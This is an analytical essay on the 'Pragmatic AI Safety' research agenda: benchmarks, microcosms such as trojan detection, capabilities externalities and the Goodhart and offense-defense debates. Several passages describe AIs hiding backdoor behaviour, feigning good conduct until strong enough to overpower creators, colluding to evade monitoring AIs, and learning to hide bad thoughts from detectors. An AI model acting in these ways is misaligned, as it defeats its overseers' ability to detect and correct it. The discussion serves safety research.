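# Pragmatic AI Safety #4: the case for tractable, measurable safety research

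## What the post recommends and why it prizes measurement

Pragmatic AI Safety (PAIS) is an approach to research on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside set it out in 2022 in a sequence of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. They advise researchers to choose problems on which they can measure progress with existing AI systems, and to check that the work does not also make AI more capable in general. They give this advice most fully in the fourth essay, "Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities" ("the post").

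The dangers they have in mind are existential risks, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a companion paper to the sequence, as risks that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Examples include human extinction and a permanent loss of control to machines. Alignment commonly means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word for one of four areas of safety research, the one that deals with hazards inside the model, such as dishonesty, power-seeking and dangerous goals. The other three areas, which PAIS also counts as safety research, are robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (noticing hazards) and systemic safety (reducing risks that arise in the organisations and institutions around a system).

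Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley when the sequence came out. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) lists him as executive director of that San Francisco nonprofit. Woodside has a computer science degree from Yale. He worked on machine learning safety at Berkeley and at the Center for AI Safety before joining CSET, a Georgetown research centre, according to its profile *Thomas Woodside*. By 2022 Hendrycks had helped build several widely used tests of AI systems, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Earlier in the sequence, he and Woodside tell readers to ask how a researcher's incentives fit the researcher's beliefs. It is fair to ask that about them, since they recommend a kind of work at which Hendrycks had already succeeded.

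### Two styles of research and a third

Hendrycks and Woodside criticized the two main styles of safety research they saw. The older style is conceptual and mathematical, and starts from hypothetical future systems. They call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its practitioners have no agreed method and are still unsure which questions to pursue. Hendrycks and Woodside thought it had made little progress, partly because deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data, which underlies most modern AI) is hard to describe in the exact mathematical terms that these researchers want. In the newer style, established safety teams, many of them in industry, run experiments on real neural networks. These teams get quick feedback, but they often don't clearly separate making AI safe from making it more capable.

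Both complaints are largely about growth. A field without an agreed method cannot take in many newcomers, and a field whose safety work also speeds up AI becomes more dangerous as it expands. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the field to grow. Hendrycks went through the few thousand papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences, and found that about 2% concerned safety. He and Woodside thought the share across all of machine learning should probably exceed 30%.

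Their alternative has three pillars, listed on the sequence's index page, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. One is "ML research precedents", the habits that have let the machine learning community solve technical problems. Researchers break a distant goal into small empirical problems, score every contribution in the same way, and face anonymous reviewers. Another is "minimal capabilities externalities", the rule that safety research should avoid advancing AI's general abilities as a side effect. The Center for AI Safety has since adopted a version of this rule and, according to its *Research Projects* page, rules out work that improves safety only by improving a model's general capabilities. The third is a "sociotechnical systems view", in which accidents come from incentives, rules and organisational culture as well as from the machine itself.

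Pragmatic AI Safety #4 presents PAIS as a complement to other approaches and says explicitly that it is not meant to replace them. It argues that one researcher may sensibly bet everything on the most promising-looking idea, but if a whole field does so and the idea fails, the field has nothing left. Its example is the safety community's early concentration on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, while most of machine learning was moving elsewhere. The post therefore objects to how much of the field's effort goes to conceptual work, and defending that work as one line of research among several does not contradict it.

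### Where outsized impact comes from

The post's argument about choosing a project starts with the claim that a small fraction of research produces most of the value. It supports this with citation data from earlier in the sequence. Among papers at twelve leading conferences in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%. The post describes three processes that can produce such uneven results.

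The first is multiplication. When factors are multiplied rather than added, one close to zero makes the whole result small, even if the others are strong. For example, if one imaginary researcher scores 5, 5 and 5 out of ten for time, drive and research taste, and another scores 9, 5 and 1, both sums are 15, but the products are 125 and 45. The second researcher would gain most by improving the weakest score. Raising the 1 to a 2 doubles the product to 90, while raising the 9 to a 10 increases it only to 50.

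Multiplication also explains the long tail. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve. So the product roughly follows a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that nobody should select people or ideas on a single factor. For instance, a team of only mathematics olympiad medallists may be worth less than a mixed one.

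Hendrycks and Mazeika also tell researchers to rank problems by multiplying three factors: importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how little others have explored the problem) and tractability (how much progress additional resources would probably bring). They add that a problem is more likely to be tractable if researchers have measurable benchmarks for it and are improving on them. A vital problem therefore scores low if nobody knows how to make progress on it. The ranking depends heavily on the estimate of tractability, which is hardest to make where no one has yet tried to measure anything.

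The second process is preferential attachment, in which whoever is ahead tends to pull further ahead. A student with a successful early paper finds better advisers, more computing power and more readers for the next paper, and some of that advantage may have begun as luck. The authors conclude that doing well early in a career helps a great deal later.

The citation data can't show how much each process contributes, because both would produce the same skew. Hendrycks and Woodside also report a correlation of 0.55 between the log citation counts of researchers' first-author papers from 2016–17 and those from 2018–20, among people who had started publishing at these conferences in 2015. They take this as a sign that success is not all luck, but an early lead that compounds would produce the same correlation. They acknowledge that citations track influence on the field, which is only loosely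 related to value.

The third source, and the one that does the most to guide the choice of problem, is the "edge of chaos", a term from the study of complex systems for the narrow band between disorder and rigid order. Education has a similar idea, the zone of proximal development, in which exercises are hard enough to require thought but not too hard to understand. In research, the chaotic side holds problems that nobody knows how to approach. The authors place much of the work on "futuristic" risks there, since it is unclear which systems those risks will arise from. On the orderly side, the easy gains have already been made. High returns come from bringing order to part of the chaotic region.

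The post gives some questions for judging whether an area is ripe in this sense:

- Has there been substantial development in the past year, or a change in how people describe the problem?
- Is it hard to predict which changes of method will succeed?
- Is there a new and coherent area that few have explored? (An area that has stayed confused for a long time is more likely to be plain chaos.)
- Has anyone come close to making something work without quite managing it?

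Along with the questions, the post recommends two working habits. Researchers should keep a list of ideas that fail today and return to it whenever the field or the available models change. They should also limit each project to one or two departures from normal practice. A project needs at least one to add anything, but other people may not understand it if it has too many.

### Metrics and microcosms

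A metric is a number that tracks some property of a system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score systems with a metric. The post's model example of work at the edge of chaos is designing a new metric. Until a metric exists, researchers struggle to make progress in an area or even to know whether they have made any. Once they have one, they can compare methods directly and keep small improvements that would otherwise go unnoticed. A good metric also lets people who have never thought about the underlying risk work on it, because they can see a low score and try to raise it. One researcher might redirect many others this way, which is why the authors rate metric design so highly among the ways to have a large effect.

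The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide by Hendrycks that Woodside helped draft in 2022, applies all three processes to benchmarks themselves. A benchmark's qualities multiply together, so one serious defect, such as software that nobody can install, may prevent anyone from using it. Popular benchmarks attract more users. The designer also has to work at the edge of chaos, turning a vague idea into a single number.

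Much of the guide's advice concerns ease of use. Designers should report one overall score, because researchers will not remember eight. They should start with tasks on which present systems do badly, and show in the original paper that a new method can beat a trivial one. Scoring should need no further human judgement once the benchmark exists. The test set should be large enough to reveal a 1% improvement, which Hendrycks says usually takes at least a few thousand examples. If a model answers half the questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points on 300 questions and 0.9 points on 3,000. A one-point gain is therefore too small to detect on the smaller test and barely detectable on the larger one, unless researchers compare the two models question by question.

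No one can test AI systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to take their measurements on substitutes. The authors call a good substitute a "microcosm", meaning a simpler problem that shares the important features of a harder one. Their example is a wind tunnel, which lets a designer make a racing bicycle more aerodynamic without a race. They also say that some simplifications go too far, and they mention certain gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares, as unrepresentative.

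Hendrycks and Mazeika argue against making the substitute as realistic as possible. A problem with every feature of the distant future may be too hard for any current method, which would leave researchers with no feedback. A microcosm lets researchers drop a bad idea within days and makes it harder for them to ignore evidence against a favourite one. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that the connection between such work and existential risk is less obvious, but they think the faster feedback more than makes up for this.

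Their companion paper uses trojans as a test case. A trojan is a behaviour that an attacker hides in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat trojans as a microcosm of hidden functions in a future AI, including the possibility that a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. They discuss Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for possible triggers by optimisation. The triggers it recovers do not look like the originals, but researchers can still use them to detect trojans with high accuracy and to train the bad behaviour away. They concede that the work could prove irrelevant if real hidden functions look very different from today's trojans, and claim only "at least some chance" that it will transfer.

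The strongest precedent for microcosms is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used in capabilities research. It became central to computer vision because methods that did well on it also did well in many other applications, which researchers could check because those applications existed. Researchers can't yet check whether methods that work on trojans also work on strong AI, so ImageNet's success supports the use of microcosms in safety research less than it first appears to.

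### Why start early

The post argues that researchers should start safety work now, even if later systems are the ones that matter. Its argument borrows from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and colleagues, 2021), a list of research directions. Frola and Miller, writing on aircraft for the US Department of Defense in 1984, estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fixed the problem. People also need time to find the faults in safety methods. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours suffice for any map) stood for years before anyone noticed the flaw.

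Other reasons concern the research process. Safety work has many stages that must happen in order, as people notice a problem, clarify it, measure it, try solutions and then often restate it. Later results also build on earlier ones, so the benefits of starting early compound. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that individuals make a difference even though steady progress on many benchmarks may suggest otherwise, because that progress continues only if people keep finding ways to sustain it. They add that starting a safety trend sooner would bring a clear gain. Finally, governments in a crisis tend to use ideas that are already available, and the authors want simple, tested safety measures to be among them.

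The aircraft figure is weak support for early work, because an aircraft's design phase ends, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models and sometimes their whole method. Earlier in the sequence, the authors write that the language-processing techniques used before BERT, a Google model from 2018, are now almost entirely irrelevant, and that a safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have devised a technique that would still be useful. They think that datasets, a trained community and a culture that takes safety seriously do survive such changes. The case for early work is therefore stronger for benchmarks than for methods, which may be part of why the post emphasizes benchmarks so much.

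This durability can be a drawback, because researchers work on whatever the metric counts, and the more of them adopt it, the harder it becomes to persuade them to use another. Preferential attachment entrenches a badly chosen early metric as readily as a good one. A test can be easy to run, popular and sensitive to small gains and still measure something irrelevant. Hendrycks warns in *Devising ML Metrics* that researchers may exploit a benchmark's peculiarities (a relative of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to break down once people use it as a target), and that solving a benchmark does not solve the problem behind it. He recommends varied data, continued upkeep of the area and new benchmarks that expose the gaps in old ones. Those remedies help less when a metric misses the danger altogether than when it captures the danger imperfectly.

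Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark from Hendrycks's own group, illustrates the difficulty. Its designers labelled the morality of actions in the source code of 25 text adventure games, so that researchers can count how often an agent does something wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that the games offer few opportunities to seek power, which is one of the behaviours they fear most in advanced AI. They defend the benchmark as a necessary first step, arguing that the agents of the time could not avoid even blatantly harmful actions. Researchers would still know very little about whether an agent with a perfect score would seek power when it had the chance.

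## The case against planning only for an all-powerful AI

A perfect score on Jiminy Cricket would not reassure someone who pictures an AI far more intelligent than the people testing it. Hendrycks and Woodside call this way of judging safety ideas asymptotic reasoning: people take an AI's intelligence or power to the limit and ask what would happen there. The post gives three sample questions, which run roughly as follows:

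- Why improve a safety capability now, when future systems will perform so well anyway?
- If some variable were infinite, wouldn't the safety problem be completely solved?
- Won't a proposed safeguard fail completely, since we can assume an infinitely powerful adversary?

The same habit can therefore make a problem look as if it will solve itself, or make every safeguard look useless. Hendrycks and Woodside think the habit arises from good intuitions, and they call imagining an all-powerful AI a useful exercise, but they object to basing all research on it.

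### Four complaints about starting from a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Researchers who start by imagining one often ask how to prove that it is completely safe. Hendrycks and Woodside first object that this makes the work less tractable, because such proofs will be very hard to find for deep learning. They point out that security engineers work without such proofs. For example, nobody has proved that RSA, an encryption method central to internet security, is unbreakable.

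Their second complaint is that researchers get very little feedback, since nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent. The approach also encourages people to add safety measures to a finished superintelligence instead of building them into its predecessors.

Third, this research usually assumes a single superintelligence working against humanity. There may be several, and some may restrain the others. An AI could also surpass people in only one dangerous field, such as designing biological weapons, and cause a catastrophe before any superintelligence exists.

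The last complaint is that work on a hypothetical all-powerful AI does little to improve safety culture among the engineers who will build strong AI, and gives policymakers no tested measures to use in a crisis.

The points about narrow but dangerous systems and about institutions hold whatever one thinks of superintelligence, since both concern risks that planning only for an all-powerful AI leaves out. The complaint about proofs is weaker, because the best-known pessimist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not ask for them. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which long specialised in theoretical work of this kind. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published in June 2022, he writes that he is not talking about provable alignment. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Yudkowsky would accept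 a powerful AGI that did a world-changing engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that nobody is on course to achieve even that.

### What Goodhart's law does and doesn't imply

Much of the pessimism about safeguards draws on Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. Popular versions leave out "tend to". The entry *Goodhart's Law* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, says that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes a target. It illustrates this with the story of a Soviet factory whose managers, graded on how many shoes they produced, started making tiny ones.

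In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson formulate a much stronger version, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, under which virtually any goal leads to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They ask which formal models could be used to study it.

Hendrycks and Woodside think people often assume something close to this strong version when they have evidence only for the weak one. If the strong version were true, no powerful AI could be directed safely, and Goodhart's observation doesn't establish that. They add that the law applies to proxies for what people care about, such as the number of smiling humans. It is a reason to expect trouble from maximising a proxy, but not from maximising what is actually good.

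That last point is correct but not very reassuring, because developers can only give a machine a proxy for the objective they intend. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues in general terms that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee that a trained system departs from the intended objective, however well developers specify it.

The post concludes from the weaker law that developers need both counteracting systems and goal refinement. Counteracting systems detect when an optimiser is exploiting its target and act against it. Goal refinement is needed because every proxy has some approximation error, though some have less than others. For example, the US government's figure for real GDP measures economic health better than a nominal figure in a text file on somebody's computer. A stronger optimiser finds and magnifies these errors, so as its power grows, developers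 must either reduce the errors or make them harder to exploit.

Goal refinement can work only if errors show up in time to be fixed. Suppose an AI chooses whichever plan gets the highest score, and one plan in a million is worthless but gets a perfect score because of a flaw in the scoring. An AI that considers 100 random plans has about a 0.01% chance of meeting such a plan, while one that considers ten million will almost certainly meet one. The scoring would look reliable in nearly every test of the weaker AI, so developers would have to fix a flaw they had never seen. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point at which the scoring will fail, and concludes that general-purpose optimisation needs a limit. Hendrycks and Woodside are right that Goodhart's law doesn't prove doom, but it also doesn't guarantee the warning signs that goal refinement depends on.

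### Setting AIs to restrain other AIs

The post draws its examples of counteracting systems from human institutions. Large companies pursue profit, sometimes by unsavoury means, but in many societies they do not hire hitmen to kill rival executives, because governments make and enforce laws against it. The framers of the US Constitution expected officials to be ambitious and designed the government so that officials would check one another. For AI, Hendrycks and Woodside suggest artificial consciences, watchdog systems, lie detectors, filters for power-seeking actions and separate reward models (models that score another model's behaviour).

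"Pragmatic AI Safety #4" argues that anyone who rejects this approach must believe either that offensive capabilities always exceed defensive ones or that the two sides will collude. According to the paper, there is no decisive reason to expect a huge offensive advantage, and anyone who imagines an attacker with unlimited ability should imagine a defender with unlimited ability too.

Their best reply to asymptotic reasoning, including the complacent kind, is that the winner depends on the gap between the attacker's capability *O* and the defender's capability *D*, even when both are high. It also depends on how fast each side improves as its resources *r* grow, a difference written as d*O*/d*r* − d*D*/d*r*. Suppose both start at 100, and each doubling of resources raises the attacker's capability by 10% and the defender's by 8%. After twenty doublings, the attacker is at about 673 and the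 defender at about 466. The defender is far stronger than before but has fallen to about two-thirds of the attacker's level. Safety researchers therefore have a reason to work on the defender's rate of improvement, even if they expect every future system to be highly capable.

Which rate is higher is an empirical question, and computer security is the obvious place to look for evidence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists structural advantages for both sides. Defenders choose the digital terrain, can watch their own networks and outnumber attackers, while attackers need only one success and choose whom to strike and when. The list supports Hendrycks and Woodside insofar as it shows no general law favouring offence.

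There are also reasons to think that AI may improve offence faster. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026) argues that models improve fastest where a program can check success. A program can check whether an attack worked thousands of times with no human involved, but confirming that a system is safe may mean considering every path an attacker could take. This argument is about training incentives and isn't backed by measured growth rates, but it bears directly on the term d*O*/d*r* − d*D*/d*r*. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that defensive AI has to obey the law while hostile AI can ignore it, and that a decisive win for the attacker in a single domain could break the whole defence.

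Hendrycks and Woodside also concede that they don't expect anyone to be able to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others, so they want to prevent such a gap. Their human examples work partly because no company is that much more intelligent than the state. They call collusion "a more serious concern" and hope to make it less likely through, for instance, research on AI honesty.

Yudkowsky thinks the collusion problem defeats the scheme once the AIs are intelligent enough. He imagines one AI designing nanotechnology and another checking the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. If the checker can verify the designer's commitments, the designer can promise it half the universe for letting a dangerous design through. In general, he expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other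 and not with humanity.

Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) takes a more qualified view, distinguishing a single AI that could take over the world from a group that could do so by coordinating. People may be able to prevent the single-AI case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough. But if only AIs B, C and D can hold back AI A, the four together may be able to take over. They may still be unable to coordinate, since they may have no channel that humans aren't monitoring. Carlsmith considers research on blocking coordination neglected and promising for AIs somewhat above human level, but difficult for much more intelligent ones. He also notes that AIs could disempower humanity without any agreement if many sought power at about the same time, for example during a war.

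A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that the counteracting AIs also have to be aligned, so every argument about alignment applies to them too. This is a real problem if the AI doing the monitoring is itself a capable agent with goals. It is less of a problem for a lie detector or a filter, which does one narrow job and makes no plans, and Carlsmith likewise expects non-agentic systems to help. But these tools still have to be effective against the AI they monitor. Yudkowsky warns that if developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly get better thoughts and partly get bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

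### Rules and standards

The post quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who says that people have been writing tax law for 6,000 years and multinational companies still find loopholes. He infers that rules cannot constrain a system more intelligent than the people who write them.

Hendrycks and Woodside accept this for rules, meaning requirements that are clear, objective and knowable in advance. Tax authorities rely on rules because they must process hundreds of millions of returns and because taxpayers want predictability. But the law also contains standards, which use terms such as "reasonable", "intent" and "good faith" and require a person to judge whether someone has met them. When a jury acquits a guilty defendant of murder, it is usually because evidence was missing or misread, and hardly ever because of a loophole in the definition of homicide. Neural networks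 can learn fuzzy concepts like these, so an AI's objectives need not be as brittle as a tax code.

The contrast is less sharp than the post suggests, because tax law also contains standards. Since 2010, the US tax code has expressly denied tax benefits to certain transactions that lack economic substance, even if they comply with the letter of the other rules. Companies still avoid tax, partly because they can afford better advice than the officials who apply the standard. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's own condition that standards work only if the optimiser is not too much more intelligent than the judge.

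With AI, the judge would often be another neural network, trained on human verdicts. Yudkowsky observes that human raters make systematic errors, which a model trained on their ratings will learn. A strong optimiser could then look for cases where the judge is predictably wrong. Later in the post, Hendrycks and Woodside themselves warn against assuming that a model of ethics can withstand a superintelligence's optimisation pressure, and they give this as a reason to start work on such models early. Replacing rules with standards therefore removes the gap between the letter of a rule and its purpose, but the outcome then depends on how capable the judge is relative to the optimiser.

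### Driving risk down by degrees

Hendrycks and Woodside doubt that anyone will obtain guarantees, so they want researchers to treat safety as something they can keep improving. Military and information-security organisations face intelligent adversaries, and they try to make attacks not worth the effort and risk rather than make every failure impossible. AI researchers can do the same by combining imperfect safeguards, such as anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or behaviour) and resistance to adversarial attack, so that one catches what another misses. They can also make safety features cheaper and easier to use, so developers have fewer reasons to leave them out. This reasoning is weakest where an attacker could win everything, because few risks would outweigh the gain and nobody would be left to punish the attacker afterwards.

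Hendrycks and Mazeika use "nines of reliability" to measure gradual improvement. If *p* is the probability of success, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. They assume for simplicity that existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, in which case each additional nine makes the expected lifetime of civilisation ten times as long.

An imperfect safeguard can still be worth having, because reducing the risk in each period can also greatly raise the chance of surviving a fixed stretch of time. If the chance of getting through each period safely is 99.9%, the chance of surviving 1,000 independent periods is about 37% (0.999^1,000). At 99.99%, it is about 90%.

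The calculation assumes that the periods are independent and that the rate measured in tests continues to hold. Suppose instead, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that all the safeguards share a flaw that appears only above some level of capability and is then fatal. If AI developers go past that level, the chance of survival is at most 70%, however good the tested rate is.

| Tested safety per period | Survival over 1,000 periods, no shared flaw | Survival with a 30% chance of a fatal shared flaw |
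|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 69% |

Improving reliability from 99.99% to 99.999% would gain six percentage points, while lowering the chance of the shared flaw from 30% to 20% would gain nine. Ordinary testing helps only with the first. A researcher who runs 30,000 independent trials without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 0.01%, but has no evidence about a flaw that those conditions cannot trigger.

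### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's central argument in "AGI Ruin" is that we should expect such flaws. Developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. They can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems before then, but they can't learn from a failure at the dangerous level and try again. He thinks people would work out the solution within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He also thinks staying below the dangerous level would help only for a while, because somebody else will eventually build the stronger system.

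Yudkowsky then argues that success with weaker systems may not carry over to more powerful ones. Developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they must train it in safe conditions and rely on that training to work in dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear in safe conditions. An AI can seriously consider overpowering its creators only when it has a real prospect of succeeding. An AI might also behave well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear naturally after this problem of deception does. Capabilities may also rise so quickly that many safeguards fail at roughly the same time.

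Researchers could try to produce these problems early, in the laboratory, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika hope to do with trojans. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if researchers foresaw all the dangerous problems, managed to reproduce them, and found solutions that still worked on the real versions, but he thinks these conditions would be hard to meet.

Hendrycks and Woodside answer the objection that "we only have one chance to get safety right" by arguing that although extinction either happens or doesn't, its probability is continuous and people can reduce it. This is true, and it defeats the claim that partial measures are worthless. Yudkowsky's argument is instead about whether researchers can know how far they have reduced the probability when all their evidence comes from systems below the dangerous level. A safeguard that lowers the failure rate in tests may not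 lower the chance of the shared flaw.

Carlsmith points out that a first critical try need not be frightening in itself. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is one, since the water could contain deadly poison. People have also got very hard things right the first time, including the Moon landing, by practising in similar enough situations with lower stakes. He thinks the core worry is that AI may not allow this kind of practice, perhaps because the AIs will work against attempts to find out what motivates them.

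Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" (2022). He accused Yudkowsky of often moving from the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try to the claim that nobody can learn anything about it beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. The argument resumed in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where several commenters objected that Yudkowsky had never denied that people could learn something. They read him as asking whether people will learn *enough*. The French learned a great deal from the First World War, but the Maginot Line still did not save them in 1940. Another commenter replied that the German plan also had only one chance and succeeded.

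Once both sides grant that tests teach something, the main question is how much of it transfers to more capable systems. If most of it does, the post's case for gradual improvement is strong. *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, proposes a later version of that strategy for early AGI systems. It says developers who cannot solve alignment outright should concentrate on catching and correcting misaligned models. This works as long as the safeguards can catch them.

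Christiano was optimistic about experiments, but he thought some of the highest-level questions would need careful reasoning more than empirical feedback. A plausible example is whether deception in a laboratory model is similar enough to deception by a far more capable one, since experiments on the weaker model cannot settle this by themselves.

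## Measuring whether safety research also makes AI more capable

Safety experiments on real models can also improve AI's general capabilities, a risk that purely theoretical work mostly avoids. Researchers following PAIS should minimise these side effects, which are called capabilities externalities. Hendrycks and Woodside define general capabilities as broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning, research and carrying out clear instructions. They also include helpfulness and internet access, but not skill in a single application such as climate modelling.

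Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the overall effect of greater capability on safety as mixed. A more capable model may have fewer accidents and a better grasp of what people consider harmful, but it can also do more damage.

Pragmatic AI Safety #4 therefore calls for differential safety progress, meaning an improvement in safety beyond what a rise in general capabilities would have brought anyway. It says researchers should evaluate each new method on both a safety metric and a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games. The aim is not to make models less capable, since developers would then be less likely to adopt the method.

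Safer models are also easier to sell, which could speed up AI by attracting investment. Hendrycks and Woodside accept this but think the effect is very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. They add that anyone who worried about every such effect would have to stop discussing existential risk, because that draws attention to AI too.

### Moving along the trend or above it

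The post illustrates the idea with a chart of image classifiers. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on ImageNet, and the vertical axis shows anomaly detection performance, measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

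More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies. But if this trend continued to perfect accuracy, AUROC would reach only about 88%, meaning the detector would still rank about one in eight pairs of normal and anomalous examples in the wrong order. This extrapolation suggests that better classification alone won't produce a reliable detector.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trend is AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy, with both in percent. Three ways of improving on a baseline model might then look like this:

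| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC predicted by trend | Points above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Larger model | 85 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Baseline with a new detector | 75 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| New training method | 80 | 83 | 80 | 3 |

The larger model gains four points of AUROC, but its higher accuracy predicts all four, so there is no differential progress. The new detector achieves the same AUROC with an unchanged classifier, so its whole gain is differential. The new training method is harder to judge because its AUROC is three points above the trend, but it also adds five points of accuracy. A researcher who only wants a better balance between safety and capabilities would accept it, while one who wants to avoid externalities altogether would not.

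A researcher's intentions don't affect where a method falls on the chart. Self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, improved several measures of robustness even though its developers mainly wanted more capable models. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, almost no paper on adversarial robustness had improved accuracy. Work on anomaly detection often just extracts more information from a model without changing it.

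### Separating safety goals from capability goals

Some safety goals include a capability goal. Hendrycks and Woodside divide truthfulness into accuracy, which they count as a capability, and calibration and honesty, which they count as safety goals. A model is accurate if its answers are correct. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. It is honest if its answers match what it internally represents as true. A model trained to seek the truth as well as possible would be a general research tool, and people would probably use it to build stronger AI.

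Honesty research could also make AI more capable. In the fifth essay of the sequence, Hendrycks and Woodside note that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which might let developers draw more advanced abilities out of it.

Hendrycks and Woodside make a similar distinction between kinds of values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs, such as which of two summaries is better. People prefer more intelligent models, so training on these "task preferences" also makes a model more capable. They recommend machine ethics instead, which involves teaching models about wellbeing, autonomy, promises, special obligations and other things moral theories treat as important. They expect this to reveal much less about how to perform general tasks, and to stay relevant in a world very different from today's.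 But machine ethics research could still make models more capable if a researcher improved a model's general ability to predict the world in order to help it judge the consequences of actions.

### What a strict rule costs

In 2023 Christiano and Hendrycks argued online about whether safety researchers should avoid work that also improves capabilities. Christiano rejected the view that making AI more capable makes it safer. He wrote that what matters is how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level faster doesn't help. But he thought that refusing all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays.

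He proposed valuing research as safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration of AI, where *X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of acceleration, and another produces 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration. The first is worth 10 − *X* and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever *X* is below 9.

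Christiano also roughly estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers crowd each other out and progress depends heavily on computing power. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models sooner to study their safety, since researchers can do most of that work later.

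Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but said that researchers shouldn't make decisions by estimating it, because they face uncertainty, competition and strong incentives to make models more capable, and are prone to motivated reasoning. He therefore wanted them to aim to improve capabilities as little as possible. His example was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that an OpenAI alignment team trained with RLHF to follow instructions. He thought it had brought ChatGPT forward considerably, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the publicity around ChatGPT's release. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and had used it for research without attracting much attention.

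Christiano and Hendrycks disagreed partly about definitions. Christiano argued that robustness and honesty research has externalities if it works, because unreliable and false answers keep companies from deploying AI. Hendrycks replied that he meant general capabilities, which researchers can measure, not commercial value. He also said he couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In another discussion, a commenter offered Hyena, a design for handling longer inputs. Its creators cite interpretability research, which shows some influence but not how much the research contributed.

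Christiano's formula is a sensible way to compare projects if people can estimate its quantities. Hendrycks objects that they can't be trusted to, and small biases do matter. Suppose the researchers on the 10-and-1 project have overestimated its safety benefit by a factor of two and underestimated its acceleration by the same factor. The true values are then 5 and 2, and the project beats the cautious one only if *X* is below 2, rather than below 9.

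Christiano's figure of less than 1% is also an average over a field. Hendrycks and Woodside think a few projects produce most of the value in research, and acceleration may be just as uneven. If so, a researcher can learn little from the average about how much a project like InstructGPT accelerates AI capabilities.

### Testing the benchmarks

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024; senior author Hendrycks) tested how far common safety benchmarks differ from measures of capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

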